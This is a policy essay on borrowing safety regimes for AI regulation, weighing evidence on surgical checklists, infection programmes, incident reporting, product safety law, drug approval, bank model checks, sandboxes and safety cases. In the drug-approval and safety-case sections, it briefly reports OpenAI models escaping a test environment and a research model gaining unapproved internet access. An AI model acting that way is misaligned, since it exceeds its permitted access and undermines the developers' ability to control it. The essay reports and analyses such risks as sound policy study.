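Ontario tried the checklist on a far larger scale. From July 2010, the Canadian province's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

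The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so they can't establish that the checklist does nothing, as is sometimes concluded. If the small drop was real, about 60 fewer patients died in three months, which would easily justify the time it takes to read a list aloud. The data do rule out an effect in Ontario close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

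Neither study had a control group. Arvid Haugen and colleagues came closer in a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015. In this design, every group eventually adopts the practice, but in random order, so the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. Five surgical specialties introduced the checklist one after another over ten months.

| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
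|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals in eight countries, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | Two hospitals in Norway, random order of adoption | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

Of the three, the Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself prevents complications. But it covered only five groups, and the staff knew when they had started using the list.

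Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that the WHO surgical checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events. A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, includes a study of all Scotland's acute hospitals by Ramsay and colleagues, who found that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms. They saw no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

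### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients had less to gain from the surgical checklist than patients in the 2009 eight-hospital study. About 61 percent of Ontario's operations were day cases, compared with about 10 percent in the study. Deaths fell significantly in the study's hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1 percent. In the four hospitals in rich countries, they fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. The study therefore did not clearly show that the checklist would reduce deaths in a hospital system like Ontario's.

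Lower risk doesn't explain the whole difference, because complications in the four rich hospitals fell significantly. Measurement may explain some of the rest. Haynes and colleagues employed trained staff to look for complications, whereas Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss some complications but are much more reliable for deaths.

The amount of local work also differed. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used some special programme or teaching to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. But in an American hospital study by Tillman and colleagues, included in the 2016 review, deaths did not fall despite team training, monitoring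 and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery did fall by half.

It is unclear whether Ontario's surgeons really used the checklist. Hospitals there reported compliance of at least 98 percent after June 2010. The main doubt is in the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which covers an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations after it became compulsory. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, but that comparison overstates the checklist's benefit because teams are most likely to skip it when a patient is already close to death.

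The Ontario data give little support to the idea that the mandate spoiled the checklist by turning it into paperwork. Hospitals that adopted the checklist before most others and before public reporting began did no better than those that adopted it late. The safer conclusion is that the ministry could learn very little about what happened in operating rooms from a reported compliance rate of 98 percent, because hospitals filled in their own reports. A regulator that collects similar declarations from AI companies should expect the same problem.

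### Michigan's campaign against catheter infections

Intensive care units in Michigan used a checklist against a narrower danger, infections from central venous catheters. Doctors often place these thin tubes, which end near the heart, to give patients drugs or fluids. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood and kill the patient.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. It promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site where possible, and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on a single cart. A colleague could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an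 emergency. Each unit regularly received figures on its own infections.

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter in place) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The study had no control group, and 48 of the units supplied no figures from before the programme, but the fall was larger among the 53 units with continuous data. A later randomised trial outside Michigan also found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

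England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name *Matching Michigan*, and more than 200 units took part. It succeeded on the simplest measure, as the infection rate in adult units fell by 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final figure.

The English organisers, however, had brought units into the programme in four groups. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that each new group started at about the infection rate the previous one had reached after its training. Units still waiting to join were improving just as fast as those already in the programme. Infections that patients had caught elsewhere in the hospital, which the programme didn't target, were falling just as fast too. With only a before-and-after comparison, like the one in Michigan, the organisers would have credited the programme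 with the entire fall.

This comparison may understate the programme's effect, because the waiting units knew about the programme and could read its advice. But most of the improvement would probably have happened without it.

### What England copied and what it left out

Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. One unit had transformed its practice because of the programme. Five had used it to strengthen work already under way, and 11 had changed little. Julian Bion, a co-author of the paper, was also the programme's senior clinical lead, so hostility is unlikely to explain its unfavourable conclusion.

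The English version kept most of Michigan's components but changed how people experienced them:

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| The five practices | New to the units as a single checklist | Government policy since 2007, apart from small changes |
| Meetings | Statewide workshops every six months, usually overnight | Two training events of up to a day each |
| Contact between units | Continuous, by conference call | Calls dropped after poor attendance |
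| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| Infection figures | Infection control staff independent of the unit were asked to report them | Each unit chose its own method |

Many English doctors saw the programme as one more order from a government that already punished hospitals for missing infection targets. One said the only difference from existing practice was wearing a hat. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the catheter, and two units used it that way consistently. Other units treated it as a form for auditing the work afterwards.

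In the unit that transformed itself, staff had thought their infection rate was acceptable and were shocked when they collected the figures. A young senior doctor then persuaded his colleagues to follow the checklist while a nurse watched, and he encouraged nurses to interrupt anyone who broke the rules. Airlines teach their captains and co-pilots something similar. No checklist can produce this behaviour unless senior people are willing to accept correction.

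*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) had already proposed six reasons for the original success. Units felt pressure to join because others had. Regular contact created a community with shared standards. Its members came to see infections as a problem they could solve together, instead of an unavoidable consequence of intensive care. Several measures, including the checklist, changed bedside habits. Infection figures made poor performance hard to ignore. Finally, the organisers relied mostly on persuasion but could threaten sanctions when a unit fell behind.

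The paper warns against copying the visible parts of a programme without knowing what made it work, much as Legrand thought a legislature could copy a statute's words without its meaning. But the six reasons are a theory that researchers and two of the programme's leaders developed afterwards. Nobody observed the Michigan units during the programme in the way that Dixon-Woods and colleagues later observed the English ones. The leaders of a successful programme may also overestimate how much their leadership mattered.

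England also began with half of Michigan's infection rate, so it had less room to improve, whatever it copied. A later American programme helps to separate these explanations because it deliberately chose intensive care units with high infection rates. IVTeam's *multistate programme to reduce crbsi in intensive care units* reproduces the summary of a 2020 paper by Meddings and colleagues, who found no significant reduction in infections in the first two of six planned groups. Units chosen for unusually high rates tend to improve somewhat by chance, which makes this result more striking. A low starting rate therefore can't be the only reason such programmes disappoint.

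England did gain a lasting system for counting these infections, on which it had no national figures before 2009. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the body that hospitals and health agencies set up in 2011 to standardize the counting nationally, partly because units had differed so much in how they detected and reported infections. Measurement may have been the most useful part of the transplant, even though many staff had resented it as a data collection exercise.

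### Incident reporting

The other practice medicine adopted from aviation was reporting mistakes before they kill someone. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on hospital reporting, sets out the two assumptions behind it, which are that a serious accident usually follows many near misses with the same causes, and that the people who were present can describe those causes in detail that would soon be lost.

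The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked on this basis since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which runs the scheme for the aviation regulator but cannot punish anyone. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the person who sent it. They then remove the names and warn whoever can fix the problem.

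The regulator has agreed not to use these reports against the people who file them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the person filed a report within ten days. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a selfish reason to tell NASA quickly. Without that incentive, the scheme would probably collect far fewer reports.

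Britain's health service drew on aviation when it set up a national reporting system in the early 2000s. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, a 2011 article, says the system had collected more than a million reports, including 135,247 from surgery in a single year. That is about 370 surgical reports a day. Spending half an hour on each would take around 40 full-time analysts.

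Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied the collection of reports but lost much of what airlines did with them. Airlines used reports mainly to notice new or surprising risks, which experienced staff then investigated with the people involved. Health services encouraged staff to report almost everything, then counted the reports and often treated the totals as a measure of safety. But the total can rise because a hospital has become more dangerous or because its staff are reporting more honestly.

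The protection for people who filed reports also changed in the move from aviation to medicine. Most English reports went first into the hospital's own system and only then, without names, to the national one, so a nurse's managers could read what she had written. In *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, fear of punishment and lack of feedback were among the main reasons staff gave for not reporting. *Sick Children Crying for Help*, a 2017 commentary, describes a set of reports in which "failure to follow protocol" was a strikingly common cause. It raises the possibility that some of these came from supervisors who wanted an employee's error on record, which would mean the system was being used for discipline instead of learning.

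England has since replaced its national system. It is unclear whether hospital reporting ever reduced harm, and *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a 2024 survey of American surgeons, notes a serious lack of data showing improvement. The evidence for the aviation scheme isn't experimental either. Flying became much safer after 1976, but engines, navigation and training also improved. Macrae's account of what health services left out is persuasive, but nobody has shown how many lives a complete version of the scheme would save.

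### How far this applies to AI

The surgical studies most strongly support checklists that prevent a known mistake in a task people repeat often. Some uses of AI involve such tasks. A hospital that reads scans with an AI tool could have staff confirm for each scan that they have the right patient, that the tool has passed tests on this type of scanner, and that a doctor has looked at the image before seeing the tool's answer. The hospital could compare the number of missed tumours before and after introducing the checklist.

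Checklists suit the release of a powerful general-purpose model much less well. A developer may release one only a few times a year, and nobody has yet seen some of the dangers. A checklist can stop the developer from forgetting a test it already has, but it can't supply a test for an unknown danger. There would also be far too few releases to measure an effect like the one in Norway.

In both medicine and lending, junior staff must be able to stop the work. A loan officer who reviews an AI system's credit scores needs the same backing from managers as a nurse who watches a senior doctor insert a catheter. A regulator could check whether loan officers have that backing by watching them work or by sending in test cases.

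Incident reporting has an advantage in AI that it lacks in surgery, because many employers may use the same hiring tool, built on the same model, and a single good report could warn all of them. But California's and New York's laws on advanced models require reports from companies, and these reports are more like a hospital's official reports than a pilot's confidential one. An engineer who fears for her job would need a separate channel, run by a body that can't fine her employer and has specialists to read what she sends.

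Confidentiality would be harder to provide for people who report AI failures than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misread an altimeter, but only a few teams could describe a particular failure in a leading model, so removing the names from a report might not hide who wrote it. Reporting also can't replace tests for harms that people may not notice. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but a recruiter may never notice that a hiring tool is biased.

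Governments could borrow the research method along with the practices. A benefits agency introducing a checklist for staff who use AI could choose at random which offices start first, then compare how many wrongful refusals independent reviewers find in offices with and without it. This would cost little more than introducing the checklist everywhere at once, and it would show whether the offices still waiting were improving just as fast, as they were in England.

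## The record of sector regimes borrowed for AI

Hospitals took single practices from aviation, but AI legislators and developers have also borrowed whole regimes, which determine what a company must prove, when, and who checks the proof. The main candidates are European product safety law, drug approval, checks on banks' models, regulatory sandboxes and safety cases.

### Product safety law

A toy for children under three must not have loose parts small enough to choke on. A tester checks this by trying to fit each part into a metal cylinder about as wide as a small child's throat, and the toy fails if any part fits. The test is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it concerns an injury that doctors understand well.

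The EU regulates toys, machinery and many other goods under one set of procedures, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators set broad requirements and standards bodies turn them into tests. The manufacturer usually runs the tests itself, then attaches the CE mark that allows sale anywhere in the EU. National authorities inspect products already on the market and can order a recall. The framework works best when a product has a known purpose, stays the same after sale, and any injuries it causes are ones people recognise.

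The framework has made it much easier to trade goods across Europe, but a CE mark is only as reliable as the checks behind it. In 2024, national authorities sent 4,137 alerts about dangerous products through the EU's warning system. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although a German assessment body had certified its quality system. PIP hid the silicone before announced inspections, and French inspectors discovered the fraud only in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that assessment bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices. The EU has since made surprise audits compulsory for many medical devices.

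Kaminski and Selbst argue that the AI Act treats high-risk systems like lifts or toys, though these systems often work more like an office that makes decisions about people. The Act measures risk by the probability and severity of harm, which suits physical injuries such as a crushed finger much better than the unfair refusal of a loan. It also relies on recalls, which means accepting some harm before anyone acts. The usual test in European rights law, by contrast, is whether somebody has violated a right, however small the measurable damage.

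Product safety law also affects who enforces the Act. Early national plans assigned enforcement to a transport and communications agency in Finland, a cybersecurity agency in Italy and the data protection authorities in Luxembourg and Malta. Staff trained to find faulty goods may not recognise discrimination. Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation tends to treat a technology as something that must be fixed so that people can use it. That leaves little room to ask whether an employer or a welfare office should use AI at all, although the Act bans a few practices outright.

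The EU can partly justify this approach because other European laws protect privacy and equality. But the European Commission withdrew a planned AI liability directive in 2025, so people harmed by AI must rely on rules that differ between countries.

Kaminski and Selbst cite a related argument that the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu made shortly before the AI Act became law. The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and these don't include a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It does have broad power over the single market, so it wrote the AI Act as product safety law. Most national parliaments face no such limit, so most countries that copy the Act adopt a solution to a constitutional problem they don't have.

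Almada and Radu warn that the spread of the EU's AI Act to other countries could weaken the rights the EU wants to promote. Companies and the public may assume that an AI system that meets European standards also respects people's rights. Developers may then neglect whatever a technical standard can't easily express, such as the combined effect of many small intrusions. They think this is more likely to happen through companies than through foreign legislatures, but they expect some countries with few technical experts to copy the Act's weaknesses along with its strengths.

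The record since then supports them only in part. Vietnam copied conformity assessment, but Brazil's Senate added rights to an explanation and to human review, so a legislature can borrow the product rules and add the rights they lack. A country with no AI law loses nothing by copying a weak one, unless the copy displaces a stronger law or removes the pressure to pass one. The argument matters most for countries with weak privacy and discrimination laws, which would have little else to protect people's rights.

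### Drug approval

An American drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and it needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug. The trials usually have three phases. Researchers first give the drug to a few dozen people to look for a safe dose, then to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the last phase, they test it on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Most candidates fail at some point in this process.

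In 1962, Congress began to require proof that drugs work, after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had kept off the American market, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Reviewers then re-examined older drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984, they had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, which suggests that a company's confidence, and even its customers' experience, prove little without a controlled trial.

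Trials still miss some dangers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 on 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, the agency or the manufacturer later withdrew the drug, added a prominent warning or issued a safety notice. Some side effects are too rare to appear among a few thousand patients, or take years to develop. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

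Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a regime that requires experiments and bases licensing at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would fit frontier models badly.

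One difficulty is deciding what the regulator would approve. Every tablet of a drug has the same contents, but a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or let customers retrain it. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about AI's harms. Drug regulators know from long experience to look for liver damage or heart trouble, while an AI regulator may not know which harms to look for or how likely they are.

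AI can also harm people who don't use it. A drug mostly injures the patient who takes it, so researchers can find much of the danger by following patients. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model. Responsibility for a model is also divided among the developer, the companies that build products on it and their customers, whereas a drug application has one sponsor.

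Carpenter and Ezell think governments could learn from lighter rules and better tests first, then consider whether approval would work. This order is sensible as far as testing goes, but requiring approval also gives companies a reason to develop the tests. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell their drugs without them. An AI developer that can release a model without approval has much less reason to pay for an equally demanding study.

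The timing of an approval would matter as much as its strictness. A requirement for approval before sale would have applied too late to stop OpenAI's models from escaping their test environment. Rules that followed drug law more closely would also require approval earlier, for example before a developer gives a new model internet access.

China already has something close to pre-market permission. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the testing checks for politically forbidden content. China's experience is therefore evidence that a government can make companies wait for permission to release AI, but it is much less useful for judging whether requiring permission prevents accidents.

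### Checking models in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it.

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models so that managers knew which models the bank had and where it used them. People who had not built a model validated it by questioning its assumptions, data and theory. The bank then monitored the model in use. If a model predicted that 3 percent of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 6 percent did, the bank had to find out why.

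The guidance called good scrutiny "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get the model changed. Reviewers at JPMorgan Chase lacked one of these in January 2012, when they approved a new model of how much one of the bank's trading divisions could lose in a day. The model roughly halved the estimate. Staff ran it by entering data into spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended, which made the risk look smaller. The division went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found signs that reviewers had hurried under pressure from the division whose model they were checking.

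The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third bank regulator, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the main practices but lets banks fit them to the importance of each model. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

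The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications, but a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators excluded these systems because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks still have to govern them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

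Only some of the old practices fit generative models well. An inventory works as well for chatbots as for credit models, although few companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's sample reported keeping one. Monitoring is harder for chatbots because their answers to customers may have no later result to check against, whereas a default forecast is proved right or wrong within a year. The bank can have staff grade a random sample of answers, but this takes more labour and depends on the graders' judgment.

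Banks often buy their models, so validation also runs into the problem that Colombian companies would face. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product and check its results. It also tells banks to look at risk across models that share data or assumptions. This is good advice for generative AI because a bank's customer service, fraud and legal tools may all run on one developer's model and fail together.

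The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners titled *Super Intelligence*, the US government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks could classify systems by the consequences of a failure, how much power to act people have given them and the degree of human oversight. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Rules based on the computing power used in training would put the tighter control on the advanced model.

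*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. Examiners have had the framework for only a month, so there is no record yet of what they found with it. Bank model checks have the longest history of any regime covered here that deals with statistical predictions, but regulators have so far extended them to generative AI only as advice to their own staff.

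### Regulatory sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. A start-up with a new payment app, for example, could test it on a limited number of real customers under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. The FCA could see how the product worked before deciding how to regulate it, and the firm could learn what the regulator wanted before spending money on a full launch. The approach spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026).

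In the best-known study of the British sandbox, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. Entrants' chance of raising any capital rose by about half. Investors probably took the regulator's attention as a sign that a firm was sound and would win a licence.

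However, the FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to its first two groups, so some of the benefit may come from its skill in picking promising firms. More importantly for a safety regulator, funding doesn't measure whether customers lost less money or received better products, so a sandbox could attract investors without improving safety.

The AI Act is the first EU law to make member states set up sandboxes. As adopted in 2024, it gave each country until August 2026 to have at least one. A provider develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authority, then receives an exit report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Small companies get priority. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act also lets providers test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, with the subjects' informed consent.

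A regulatory sandbox offers less to an AI company than to a financial one. The FCA could relax its own rules, which a start-up would otherwise have had to meet before serving any customers. The EU's duties for high-risk AI have not begun, so an AI authority has little to relax yet. An AI system may also fall under laws that the authority doesn't control. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies fear that joining a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices.

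The AI Act only partly removes this fear. A company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act. It avoids fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law also took part in the supervision. The company remains liable for harm to other people, which is right, since the people affected by the test never agreed to take on its risks so that the regulator could learn.

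Seferi (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes as legal transplants*, identifies what these sandboxes need to succeed in their new setting. European, national and sector authorities have to coordinate, and regulators have to learn from the tests and change their rules and habits in response. The last condition concerns how law and technology interact, especially "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new conformity assessment. If a developer keeps updating a system after it leaves the sandbox, the exit report may soon describe a version the company no longer sells. Seferi suggests that authorities could use sandboxes to work out which changes matter.

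Regulators still have little experience with AI sandboxes. Spain set one up by decree in 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues mention a lack of success stories as one reason companies hesitate to join sandboxes. They also think many sandboxes need better technical facilities, because legal advice alone produces no data on whether a system is accurate or biased. A regulator that wants evidence on safety should record errors and complaints during the test and compare them with results from similar systems outside the sandbox.

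### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Since 1992, British law has barred operators from running an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. British nuclear operators had already worked under a similar system for decades.

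A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a gas leak on this deck will not reach the living quarters". The operator breaks this into smaller claims about detectors, valves and walls, then supports each with evidence from tests, calculations or past failures. The regime relies on the operator knowing its own plant better than any inspector, and on the inspector knowing enough to challenge the argument. It also benefits from decades of engineering data on how often valves and detectors fail.

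Britain has had no offshore fire or explosion as deadly since Piper Alpha. Safety cases may be part of the reason, but the industry also changed its equipment, training and regulator after the disaster. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases have a built-in danger, because a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence when it should be looking for ways the system could kill someone.

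The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is the standard example of a flawed safety case. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. More than 40 percent of the hazards in it were still open, and another 30 percent had no classification.

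Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because the Nimrod had flown for over 30 years and they assumed it was safe. The safety case missed the danger that probably caused the fire, which was fuel meeting a very hot pipe. The independent adviser failed to challenge the work properly. Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who use the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would begin by looking for danger.

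AI researchers took up safety cases in earnest in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well despite having the ability, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework provides for safety case reviews before the company launches models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability.

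OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. These stages are more like those of a drug trial than a single inspection before sale. They could catch a dangerous model while few people have access to it. OpenAI had good reason to start the reviews early, because it had paused training that September after a research model gained limited internet access.

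A developer that reviews its own safety case has copied only part of the offshore regime, which also requires an outside regulator to accept the case. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, but they don't have to wait for the office to agree. Nimrod also shows that an outside reviewer doesn't guarantee a sound safety case. A developer could easily repeat the "safe anyway" mistake by reasoning that its previous model had caused no disaster, though a new model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. A useful check would be to pay a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and to publish the developer's response.

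### Whether these regimes need a causal theory

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) raises an objection to most of these transplants, arguing that a safety test is useful only if a causal theory connects its result to what happens later. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at one speed should also protect them at lower speeds, because the physics is the same. A deep learning model picks up statistical patterns that nobody fully understands, so a good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to a slightly different one. A regulator can therefore learn little about how the model will behave in use from its score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions.

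*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a developer can gain regulatory approval with good scores on a test that has become too easy or that suits its model. The approved model may still carry risks that the scores don't reveal.

The five regimes rely on different links between evidence and later safety, and AI strains each of them in its own way:

| Regime | Link between the evidence and later safety | What weakens it for general-purpose AI |
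|---|---|---|
| Product safety | A known mechanism, such as a small part blocking a throat | The model has no fixed purpose, so testers can't list the ways it may cause harm |
| Drug approval | Trial patients resemble later patients, and the drug stays the same | Users try things that testers didn't, and updates change the model |
| Bank model checks | Staff compare predictions with defaults and losses | Much of the output has no later result to compare |
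| Sandboxes | Real customers use the product under supervision | A small trial will miss rare failures |
| Safety cases | An explicit argument, often with data on how parts fail | Developers have little data on how often safeguards fail |

Only product safety and parts of safety cases depend mainly on a known mechanism. Drug trials are the best reply to *Beyond Benchmarks*, because they often work without one. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before researchers explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A trial can predict a drug's effects because researchers compare similar groups of patients and later patients resemble those in the trial. *Beyond Benchmarks* accepts that a causal theory need not be complete. The less complete the theory has to be, the closer a well-designed AI test comes to a drug trial.

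The Federal Reserve also accepts that, for some of banks' models, comparing results with those of other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. It expects banks to keep checking a model's results for as long as they use it, because customers and markets change.

Many high-risk uses of AI can meet this standard. Suppose a hospital tests a tumour-detection tool on 1,000 randomly chosen scans that contain a tumour, and the tool misses 20. Its true miss rate on similar scans is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 percent, even if nobody understands how it works. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating a different population, the estimate is no longer reliable and staff need to repeat the test. The objection to testing is therefore weak for tools that do one task on cases that stay similar over time.

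The objection is much stronger against approving a general-purpose model on test results alone. If a model makes no dangerous error in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million error-free conversations. Even at that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could produce up to 100 dangerous errors daily. These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack will search for the cases the testers missed.

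Regulators can respond by collecting evidence after release as well as before it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows that they could build rules on a method called testing by betting. An auditor starts with an imaginary sum and bets, case after case, against the claim that a system meets a standard. If the claim is true, the auditor should not expect to win, so growing winnings are evidence that the system falls short. The auditor can check the total at any time and keep testing, which suits a model that millions of people use every day. But a failure can count as evidence only after the auditor has seen it, which is too late if the failure is a catastrophe.

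For the worst dangers, a developer therefore has to limit the harm a failure could cause, for example by keeping a model off the internet or restricting who can use it. Engineers can often explain why such a barrier should work even when they can't explain the model. This favours safety cases over a pass mark on a benchmark, because in a safety case the developer has to state which barriers it relies on, and critics can challenge each one.

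*Beyond Benchmarks* originally proposed relying on human oversight rather than tests for high-risk uses. Oversight has the same difficulty, because nobody has a full causal theory of how a loan officer decides whether to trust a score. Employers and regulators judge people by examinations, trial periods and past results, and they can judge oversight similarly, for example by counting how many deliberately wrong scores loan officers catch.

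## How medical, transport and financial regulators take in outside AI rules

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, banks and insurers had their own safety rules long before the EU's AI Act. Since 2024, they have had to fit this general law, written outside their fields, into those rules.

### Two routes into regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the product safety laws that can make an AI system high-risk. Section A contains eleven laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. A company that puts high-risk AI into one of these products must comply with both the AI Act and the product's own law. Section B covers aircraft, cars, trains and other products with long-established approval systems, many of which follow international agreements. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to these products. Instead, EU lawmakers must take its requirements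 into account when they write new technical rules for the sector.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. European device law requires an outside assessor for most diagnostic software, which makes this software high-risk under the AI Act. Device law already requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require bias checks on the training data, automatic logs, and a design that lets a radiologist understand and override the result.

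The same assessor can check a medical device against both the device rules and the AI Act in one procedure, and the company that makes the device can add AI risks to the risk and quality systems it already runs. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, existing device assessors have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

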